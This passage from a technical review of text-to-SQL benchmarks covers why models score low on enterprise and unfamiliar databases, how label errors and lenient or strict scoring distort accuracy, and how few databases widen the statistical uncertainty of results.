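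On BEAVER, GPT-5.2 reached only 10.8% accuracy even in the best agentic system that Chen and colleagues tried. Most of the questions are synthetic. Chen and colleagues collected 254 usable queries from one month of logs and reports, and extracted 594 templates from them for features such as joins, nesting and domain knowledge. GPT-5.2 filled these templates with tables and columns and combined them into 8,874 further queries, which experts checked. Users might not ask for these combinations, even though the templates come from real queries. To avoid unnatural queries, Chen and colleagues limited how deeply the templates could nest.

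LiveSQLBench makes definitions part of the task. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) describes its knowledge base as a network in which one definition can depend on others, so a system may have to look up several to compute a single figure. The tasks include changes to the data as well as questions about it. According to LiveSQLBench's page, the large version has 480 tasks and 18 databases of about 1,000 columns each. It also changes some business rules to test whether a system applies the current one.

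The 40.2% on LiveSQLBench comes from LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. MiniMax M3's developer supplied the score, and M3 was the only model listed there in June 2026, so other models may well do better.

### Official statistics: the right figures in the wrong columns

A system can score low even when it finds the answer. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) introduced LOCuST, which has 2,559 questions in English and Dutch on 2,241 tables from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office. The questions cover 22 domains. A program generated the queries, GPT 4.1 drafted the questions, and four experts from the office checked or rewrote them.

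The tables consist largely of codes. In one table on schools, `A025280` means primary schools and `A041917` means Roman Catholic. A separate knowledge graph records what each code means, along with definitions and units. A system must first find the right table among more than a thousand tables in the question's language, then find the right codes.

Each figure in such a table is an observation. It belongs to a measure, such as the number of pupils, and to one or more dimension codes, such as the type of school and the year. Observation F1 compares the measures and codes that two queries select. If M and D are the sets of measures and codes in the gold query, and M̂ and D̂ those in the predicted query, then

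precision = (|M ∩ M̂| + |D ∩ D̂|) / (|M̂| + |D̂|),

recall = (|M ∩ M̂| + |D ∩ D̂|) / (|M| + |D|),

observation F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score is 0 if the queries have no measure in common. Execution accuracy, by contrast, requires the whole result to match.

One question asks for the average number of pupils at small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004. The gold query selects one measure and five codes, for school type, religion, size and the two years. It returns the average and three columns that repeat the codes for type, religion and size. Execution accuracy is too strict here, because a system that returned just the average would fail despite having an observation F1 of 1. But observation F1 can be too generous. A system that chose the wrong code for size would give a wrong answer and still score 0.83, because it would match five of the six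 items.

Lageweg and colleagues also report numeric F1, which compares only the numbers in the two results. The table shows scores on the 308 English test questions.

| Model | Right tables supplied | Observation F1 | Numeric F1 | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 | no | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| GPT 6 | yes | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | no | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | yes | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

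Supplying the right tables raised GPT 6's observation F1 by 25 points but left its execution accuracy unchanged, mainly because the gold results contain extra columns that its queries did not return. With the right tables, models wrote queries that selected exactly the right observations and returned exactly the right numbers, but still failed a lenient version of execution accuracy, for 17% to 53% of questions, depending on the model and language. The lenient version ignores column names and layout but penalizes missing cells. For a question about electricity use in Amstelveen, GPT 6 returned the correct amount, but the gold result also had columns for the region, period and sector.

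A second experiment supports this explanation. Lageweg and colleagues had the models return results in a layout that moves the codes into the column headings, which don't count toward the lenient score. GPT 6's lenient execution accuracy on English questions rose from 0.10 to 0.38, although more of its queries failed to run. The prompts gave some indication of the convention through formatting instructions and two worked examples, but a user who wanted one number would have little reason to object to getting only that number.

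The models' most common error was choosing the wrong codes, which all four did on 45 English questions. The search model placed all the necessary tables among its first five suggestions for only 65% of English questions. Lageweg and colleagues kept six domains, including education and energy, out of the training questions. This affects only the search model, because they did not fine-tune the language models that wrote the queries.

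### Discovering the schema by querying

A schema with thousands of columns may not fit in a prompt, and a copy of it can go out of date. In *TRUST-SQL*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave their agent no schema at all. It works in four phases:

1. It explores the database with queries about its tables and columns.
2. It proposes the tables and columns that it considers relevant.
3. It writes a query from these and runs it.
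4. It confirms its final answer, or returns to an earlier phase if something is missing.

The proposal makes the model less likely to invent table and column names. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on BIRD, non-existent tables and columns caused 26.4% of failures when the agent only explored and answered. Requiring the agent to run a query first reduced this share to 14.2%, and adding the proposal reduced it to 2.8%. Query logic failures rose from 268 to 330 because the agent now got far enough to make them.

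Jian and colleagues fine-tuned their models on examples of this procedure and then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The whole attempt earns 1 for a correct result, 0.2 for a query that runs but gives a wrong result, and 0 for one that does not run, plus a small bonus for following the procedure. The exploration earns a separate reward of 1 only if the final result is correct and the proposal contains exactly the tables and columns of the gold query. If L_full is the training loss for the whole attempt and L_schema the loss for the steps up to the proposal, the model minimises

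L_full + 0.25 × L_schema.

Accuracy on BIRD peaked at 64.5% when the researchers kept the two rewards separate, compared with 58.7% when they added them together at the end and 60.9% without the exploration reward.

The table shows what happened when they supplied the full schema after all.

| Model | BIRD, no schema | BIRD, schema supplied | Spider, no schema | Spider, schema supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
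| Qwen3-4B | 29.3 | 46.3 | 51.2 | 67.6 |
| TRUST-SQL 4B | 64.9 | 64.8 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 49.9 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| TRUST-SQL 8B | 65.8 | 65.5 | 83.9 | 84.0 |

The trained agents gained nothing from having the schema in advance. Without it, the untrained Qwen3-8B lost just two points on BIRD, so Jian and colleagues' conclusion that untrained models cannot explore on their own fits only the smaller model.

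For an agent of this kind, "unseen schema" can only mean that the schema was absent from training, because the agent reads the relevant tables before it writes its final query. Its score under a database split therefore also depends on how well it searches and how many queries it may run.

On small databases, the search can be trivial. When Jian and colleagues left out the initial fine-tuning, the 4B model learned to list every table and column in its first step, which turned the task back into one with a known schema. It still scored 59.9% on BIRD. Listing everything would take a lot of computation on a warehouse like BEAVER's.

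Exploration also reveals only what the database contains. An agent could find the Stata building's key, 32, in another table, but it could not discover the meaning of a code like the 2 in KaggleDBQA's `origin` column, which only the documentation defines. TRUST-SQL 8B scored 14.8% on the SQLite part of Spider 2.0, far below its 65.8% on BIRD, though slightly above the 10.4% of OmniSQL 7B, which was given the schema.

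### How much of the loss comes from the schema

A model's lack of training on a database seems to explain little of its low scores by itself. Missing information about what the tables mean explains more, and on the hardest benchmarks the length and logic of the queries probably explain the most. The best evidence comes from experiments that add one kind of help at a time while keeping the database and questions the same.

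Bouattour, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, ran such an experiment on 25 tables of data that Intel collects from computers in use. The 30 questions came from queries that Intel's experts had written for their own work. GPT-4.1 received exactly the tables it needed, plus the following help:

| Help in addition to the right tables | Correct answers out of 30 |
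|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Descriptions of tables and columns | 17 |
| Descriptions and worked examples | 25 |
| Descriptions, worked examples and automatic checks of the SQL | 27 |

The model and its training stayed the same throughout, so training cannot be the only way to overcome unfamiliarity with the schema. The descriptions came from Intel's data dictionary. The worked examples, presumably on the same data, can also show how Intel's analysts combine columns and present results, as the real examples did for Codex on KaggleDBQA. With so few questions, each answer changes the score by 3.3 points, but a rise from 13 to 27 is too large to dismiss.

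Choosing the tables was not the main difficulty at Intel. Without other help, GPT-4.1 also got 13 questions right when a search program gave it ten possibly relevant tables. The irrelevant tables did limit how much other help improved the results, and the best score with them was 22. At Statistics Netherlands, where the search covered more than a thousand tables, supplying the right ones made a much larger difference to which figures the models selected.

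BEAVER's queries are harder, and giving systems extra information improves accuracy less. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization for Multi-Agent Natural Language to Code* (2026) attributes the poor results on BEAVER's first version to complex schemas, intricate questions and private data that models cannot be trained on. Chen and colleagues have since tested part of this explanation by giving the system the right tables, joins, columns and stored values, along with a breakdown of each question into simpler ones. Accuracy rose from 10.8% to 30.1%. The breakdown also helps with the logic of the query, so schema problems account for at most part of this 19-point gain. The system still failed on 70% of the questions, often on grouping, sorting or advanced functions. Some gold queries may also be wrong.

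Missing definitions have a more consistent cost. The leaderboard on BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* page lists several systems both with and without the note that supplies outside knowledge:

| System | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| T5-3B (2023) | 24.05 | 11.17 |
| Codex (2023) | 36.47 | 24.86 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 39.30 | 26.77 |
| ExSL with Granite 20B (2024) | 67.86 | 57.13 |

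Accuracy with the note nearly tripled from the first system to the last, but the drop without it stayed between 11 and 13 points. For GPT-4 and the human experts, accuracy dropped by about 20 points. A better model cannot supply a definition it has no way to find. On Spider 2.0, Lei and colleagues likewise found lower accuracy on questions that require outside documents, even though the system can read those documents. These questions may also be harder in other ways.

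Dialect seems to matter less. GPT-4o scored 15.6% on the SQLite part of Spider 2.0 in Jian and colleagues' comparison and 12.98% on Lei and colleagues' Snowflake leaderboard. DeepSeek-V3 scored 15.6% and 8.78%. The questions and set-ups differ, but both models did badly even in SQLite, the most familiar dialect. At Intel, automatic checks alone reduced the number of queries that failed to run from nine to five but hardly raised accuracy, because most of the repaired queries still gave wrong results.

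The effect of ambiguous questions is harder to isolate. LiveSQLBench's questions are meant to be clear, and *BIRD-INTERACT* turns such tasks into ones where the system has to ask the user for clarification. The agent that Yang and colleagues trained did much worse on BIRD-Interact than on LiveSQLBench, but part of that difference comes from having to hold a conversation rather than from the ambiguity.

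Real questions may leave out even more. Jain (2026), in *Tursio Database Search*, compared the length of each query with the length of its question. On BIRD the two are about equally long. The query is up to 55 times as long as the question on BEAVER's research laboratory data, and up to 30 times as long in logs from Tursio, a company that sells database search. Jain takes this as a sign that business users leave tables, conditions and definitions unstated. But a precise question can also require a long query if the tables are awkwardly arranged, and BEAVER's annotators were told to mention every condition in the question.

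When a company has neither complete documentation nor clear questions, its past queries may supply some of the missing information. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 BEAVER questions, giving the model past queries, short reference cards distilled from them, or both. The combination scored highest, but the differences were too small to be conclusive with 300 questions. The cards alone did no better than the raw queries. BEAVER also lacks the records of everyday use that the method draws on in a company, so the test may understate how well the method would work in one.

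## How labels, scoring and the number of databases affect the result

Execution accuracy measures how often a system's query returns the same result as the gold query on the benchmark's data. It equals the share of questions answered correctly only if the gold queries are right, the data can distinguish wrong queries from right ones, and the scorer accepts every form of a right answer. On Spider and BIRD, all three conditions often fail. Comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar databases also rest on few databases, even when they use over a thousand questions.

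### A wrong query that passes and a right one that fails

Suppose someone asks the clinic, "Which owners in Leeds have a dog?" The test database has three owners. Ana and Ben live in Leeds and each have a dog. Cara lives in York and has a cat. The gold query returns names. One system's query leaves out the condition on dogs, and another's returns each owner's identifier along with the name.

| Query | Result on the original data | Result after adding Dan, who lives in Leeds and has a cat |
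|---|---|---|
| Gold query | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Condition on dogs missing | Ana, Ben (accepted) | Ana, Ben, Dan (rejected) |
| Identifier added | 1 Ana, 2 Ben (rejected) | 1 Ana, 2 Ben (rejected) |

Adding Dan to the data exposes the missing condition. The query that also returns identifiers is marked wrong whatever data is added, though most users would be happy with its answer.

Some scorers are more lenient about columns. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, point out that identifiers, names or both could correctly answer a request to list customers. Their software offers a score that tolerates missing or extra columns. It can also replace the predicted query's `SELECT` clause with the gold query's, which tests the rest of the query separately from the choice of columns. They note that implementations of execution accuracy differ in how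 they treat columns, row order and empty results, so two papers' scores may not be comparable even on the same questions.

### Tests on several generated databases

In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) tested Spider predictions on many databases instead of one. For each gold query, they generated an average of 94 near misses, each with a single change, such as `> 34` for `>= 34` or a missing condition. They then filled each schema with random data 1,000 times and kept a database only if it exposed a near miss that the earlier ones had not. This left an average of 42 databases per question.

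Across the predictions of 21 systems, accuracy was 6.5 points lower on the generated databases than on Spider's original data. The difference was 3.6 points on easy questions and 11.0 on the hardest. The systems' ranking hardly changed overall, but it changed more on the hardest questions. Spider's official execution accuracy now uses the generated databases, while BIRD still runs each query on a single database.

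*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for a database on which the predicted and gold queries return different results. A program translates both queries into logical constraints on a database with at most five rows per table, and a solver looks for values that make the results differ. For example, if one query selects identifiers above 1 and the other selects identifiers above 2, only the first returns a row with identifier 2.

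Applying the search to ten systems' predictions on BIRD's development set lowered every system's score by 10 to 14 points. The table shows the top six, whose ranks all changed.

| System | BIRD's own test | With the search | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL 32B | 71.3 | 57.8 | 1 to 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5 | 59.1 | 2 to 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4 | 55.0 | 3 to 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2 | 59.0 | 4 to 2 |
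| CSC-SQL 7B | 69.2 | 58.0 | 5 to 3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.7 | 55.8 | 6 to 5 |

These losses overstate how much credit BIRD had given to wrong queries, because when a prediction and the gold query return different results, either one may be wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 such disagreements for CSC-SQL 32B. The prediction was wrong in 26% and the question was ambiguous in 10%, while most of the others had a faulty gold query. If the sample is typical, wrong predictions account for only about 3.5 of the 13.5 points that CSC-SQL lost.

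One faulty gold query looks for patients with an abnormal protein level using the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the second half as false, so patients with the value `+-` count as abnormal. The mistake doesn't change the answer on BIRD's data, so correct predictions passed there, but they failed on data the search found where it does change the answer. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed on BIRD's data and failed on the data the search found. Klopfenstein and colleagues judged the gold query faulty in 31 of these and the question ambiguous in three, leaving two in which the systems were wrong.

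A missing value can have the same effect. In an example from *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a county has three schools, one of which has no recorded name. The gold query counts names and returns 2, while a predicted query that counts school codes returns 3. The prediction better answers the question of how many schools there are, but a test on this database would mark it wrong.

According to *SynSQL* (2026), missing values and stray spaces in the original benchmark databases make some queries return nothing by accident, so a wrong query that also returns nothing can pass.

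### Audits of the gold queries

In *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, Pourreza and Rafiei (2023) re-examined the 102 Spider development questions that both DIN-SQL with GPT-4 and a T5 model with PICARD had failed. For each question, two annotators judged both systems' queries and the gold query without knowing which was which. They accepted 81.6% of DIN-SQL's queries, 67.3% of the gold queries and 25.5% of T5's.

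DIN-SQL did better than Spider's gold queries, but only on questions chosen because two systems had disagreed with those queries. This selection favours faulty gold queries, so DIN-SQL may not be better across Spider as a whole. The annotators, Pourreza and Rafiei, had also developed DIN-SQL. Accepting the model queries they judged correct would add about eight points to DIN-SQL's score on the development set and two and a half to T5's.

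Ties cause some of these disagreements. If a question asks for the youngest student and two students share the lowest age, a gold query that ends in `LIMIT 1` returns only one of them. Pourreza and Rafiei rewrote such gold queries to return every tied row and also fixed ambiguous grouping. The revised queries scored 92.3% on Spider and 96.9% on BIRD against the originals. A system could therefore answer every Spider question correctly and still lose almost eight points just by treating ties and groups differently from the annotators.

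Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited BIRD Mini-Dev and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow with public gold queries. An AI agent ran trial queries to check each gold query, and SQL experts reviewed every error it reported. The experts then looked for the same mistake in other questions about the same database. They found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD questions and 62.8% of the Snow questions. (A shorter account of the audit gives 66.1% for Snow.)

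In both benchmarks, 58% of the faulty questions had a gold query that misused the data or schema. BIRD's schools database, for example, has a column that distinguishes schools from school districts, but the annotators had marked it as not useful and left it out of their queries about schools. Other errors came from missing domain knowledge. Some notes supplied with the questions define "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, which omits kindergarten. One Snow query swaps longitude and latitude.

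The 52.8% includes ambiguous questions and incorrect notes, so it does not mean that half of BIRD's gold queries are wrong. Jin and Zhu also released a version of Mini-Dev that corrects only the queries and leaves the questions and notes as they are, which meant changing 16.1% of the queries.

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and re-ran 16 systems. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, fell from 56% to 52%. The new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one (0.32, where 1 would mean the same order).

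With only 100 questions, many systems' scores are too close to rank them reliably. However, the ranking on the uncorrected sample correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the whole development set, so the small sample alone is unlikely to have caused the change in rankings.

Some scores changed because the annotators had often counted rows when they should have counted distinct people or things. CHESS had lost credit on five questions for counting correctly, while CodeS had gained credit on two for making the same mistake as the annotators. Two questions are weak evidence, but Pourreza and Rafiei saw a similar pattern on Spider, where the fine-tuned T5's queries contained errors in grouping, `LIMIT` and nested queries about as often as the gold queries did.

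Other teams also find many label errors. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, attribute over two thirds of apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA to flawed labels. One of their checks has a language model translate a query back into a question and compare it with the original question. Another runs the query on a small invented database and compares the result with the answer the question calls for. Hou, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *NL2SQLBench*, report inaccurate gold queries after re-running ten systems on BIRD and ScienceBenchmark.

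The two thirds is a share of failures, not of all questions. If a system scores 85% and two thirds of its failures come from bad labels, its accuracy is closer to 95%, provided that the answers marked correct are all correct. The share is smaller for weaker systems because they make more mistakes of their own.

### BIRD-Platinum and training on corrected labels

Training sets also contain errors. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* describes BIRD-Platinum, a corrected sample of about 2,500 questions from BIRD's training set. An expert examined each question before reading an AI reviewer's report on it, and a second expert checked the proposed correction. They found errors in 61.1% of the sample, with errors in 52.1% of the gold queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the notes.

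The AI reviewer was usually right when it flagged an error, but it found only 24.5% of all errors. The experts also made mistakes, and 16.2% of their first corrections failed the second check.

The developers used the corrected data for reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues explain that in this kind of training the model learns only from the reward, so a wrong gold query penalises the right answer. Training Kimi K2.6 on BIRD-Platinum raised its accuracy on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev by 7.2 and 5.0 points. Training it on the original labels, with almost four times as many questions, lowered its accuracy by 7.0 and 5.0 points. In a separate test, a model trained on uncorrected data counted distinct items correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

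Jin and Zhu's team produced both the corrected training set, BIRD-Platinum, and the final corrections to Mini-Dev, so part of the gain on Mini-Dev could come from the model learning the team's way of correcting labels. But training Qwen3-235B on BIRD-Platinum instead of the original BIRD labels also raised its scores on Spider 2.0, which the team had not corrected. The gains there were 11.8 points on the SQLite part and 14.0 on Snow, similar to the 11.0 and 16.1 points on the two versions of Mini-Dev, so most of the benefit seems to come from the model writing better SQL.

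Correcting the labels does not stop wrong queries from passing by coincidence. While Kimi trained on BIRD-Platinum, a checker like the one in *SpotIt* found that 32.8% of the queries that had returned the gold result were not equivalent to the gold query. This rate did not fall as training went on. One of these queries computed the average price of the items in a customer's orders instead of the average order total, and the results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item.

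Some questions in the corrected sets are still ambiguous. The best Kimi model scored about 93% to 94% on these sets, and its developers judged 69% of its remaining failures to be valid readings of an unclear question.

### Why a thousand questions may count as fewer than two hundred

Questions about the same database are not independent trials, although the usual margin of error for an accuracy score assumes they are. A system that misinterprets `visit.fee` will get many questions about spending wrong, and one that joins the clinic's tables correctly will get many questions right. Label errors also cluster within databases. Jin and Zhu list nine BIRD questions about one medical database where the questions' notes calculate patients' ages incorrectly, and six about another database where the gold queries confuse the owner of a post with its editors.

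Let r be the correlation between a system's success on two questions about the same database. If r is 0, the questions are independent. If r is 1, the system gets all the questions about a database right or all of them wrong, so each database provides only one observation. With m questions per database, the variance of the accuracy score is larger than for independent questions by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

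In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, the 1 comes from each question's own variance, and (m − 1)r comes from its correlation with the other questions about the same database. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

Spider's development set has 1,034 questions on 20 databases, or 51.7 per database. Assume that r is 0.1 and accuracy is 70%. Then

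design effect = 1 + 50.7 × 0.1 ≈ 6.07,

effective sample size = 1,034 / 6.07 ≈ 170,

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 170) ≈ 3.5 points.

Treating the questions as independent would give a standard error of only 1.4 points and a 95% interval (about two standard errors either side of the score) of 67–73%. Without that assumption, the interval widens to 63–77%.

BIRD's development set has about 50% more questions than Spider's but only 11 databases, so its accuracy estimates are less precise unless r is small. The table gives standard errors in percentage points at 70% accuracy, assuming each database has the same number of questions.

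| Test set | Questions | Databases | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, development | 1,034 | 20 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| BIRD, development | 1,534 | 11 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| KaggleDBQA | 272 | 8 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 7.7 |

When r is 0.1, BIRD's 1,534 questions are equivalent to about 103 independent ones. Making the score much more precise would require more databases, because adding questions about the existing databases cannot raise the effective sample size above the number of databases divided by r, which is 110 here.

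No measured value of r seems to be available for these benchmarks, and papers rarely publish the per-database scores needed to estimate it. If a system's accuracy varies between databases with a standard deviation of s, and its overall accuracy is p, then r is roughly

s² / (p(1 − p)).

At 70% accuracy, an r of 0.1 means a standard deviation of about 14 points between databases, and an r of 0.05 means about 10. Differences of that size are plausible, since label quality alone could make scores vary widely. A 2024 audit by Wretblad and colleagues, summarised in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL*, found errors or ambiguity in 15% to 49% of questions, depending on the database.

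Reported intervals can ignore the correlation (r) between questions on the same database. BIRD-Platinum reports that its model scored 93.8% on 498 corrected questions, with a 95% interval of 91.3% to 95.6%, which assumes the questions are independent. The interval would run from about 89% to 99% if r were 0.1 across BIRD's 11 development databases. The human score of 92.96% lies inside both intervals, but the wider one also allows for a model that is several points worse than people.

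Comparing two systems on the same questions is more precise than either score alone, because a difficult database usually lowers both. Comparing familiar with unfamiliar databases lacks this advantage when the two test sets differ. If one score has a standard error of 3.5 points and the other 1.4, the standard error of their difference is about 3.8, and a gap of up to seven points could easily be chance. The 22-point gap that Wang and colleagues measured on Spider is far too large to be chance, but the gaps of about three points that Somov and Tutubalina found for T5-3B and Llama 3, in opposite directions, could be.

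### How each problem changes the gap between familiar and unfamiliar databases

Let a be the share of questions that a system really answers correctly, h the share of its right answers that the scorer rejects, and f the share of its wrong answers that the scorer accepts. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f.

If h and f are the same on familiar and unfamiliar databases, subtracting one score from the other gives

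measured gap = real gap × (1 − h − f).

Suppose a system's true accuracy is 90% on familiar databases and 70% on unfamiliar ones, and the scorer rejects 15% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. The measured scores are 77.5% and 62.5%, so the real gap of 20 points looks like 15. When the scorer's error rates are the same on both kinds of database, its errors shrink the measured gap but cannot create one.

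Labeling errors that a system can learn from training examples can create a false gap between its scores on familiar and unfamiliar databases. If annotators always return identifiers, or always ignore the column that separates schools from districts, examples from that database can teach a system to do the same. The scorer then rejects fewer of its right answers on familiar databases and also gives it credit for copying the annotators' mistakes. Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly on both kinds of database, but the scorer rejects 5% of its right answers on familiar databases and 20% on unfamiliar ones. Even if the scorer accepts no wrong answers, the measured scores are 76% and 64%, a 12-point gap although the system is equally accurate on both.

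| Problem | Effect on the measured gap | Can it create a gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Data too limited to expose wrong queries | usually narrows it | only if the data are more revealing on one side |
| Gold query errors that training cannot teach | usually narrow it | only if they are more common on one side |
| Annotators' habits and repeated mistakes | widen it | yes |
| Few databases | widens or narrows it by chance | yes |

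Annotators' habits probably inflate the gap most in a cross-benchmark test, because the system is trained on a different benchmark and cannot learn the habits shared across the test benchmark's databases.

The chance effect of having few databases does not average out across papers, because nearly everyone uses the same split.

Chang and Fosler-Lussier kept the test questions fixed and changed only the worked examples. This removes chance differences between databases but not the effect of annotators' habits, so it is unclear how much of Codex's 45-point gain on KaggleDBQA came from useful knowledge of the database and how much from copying its annotators' habits.
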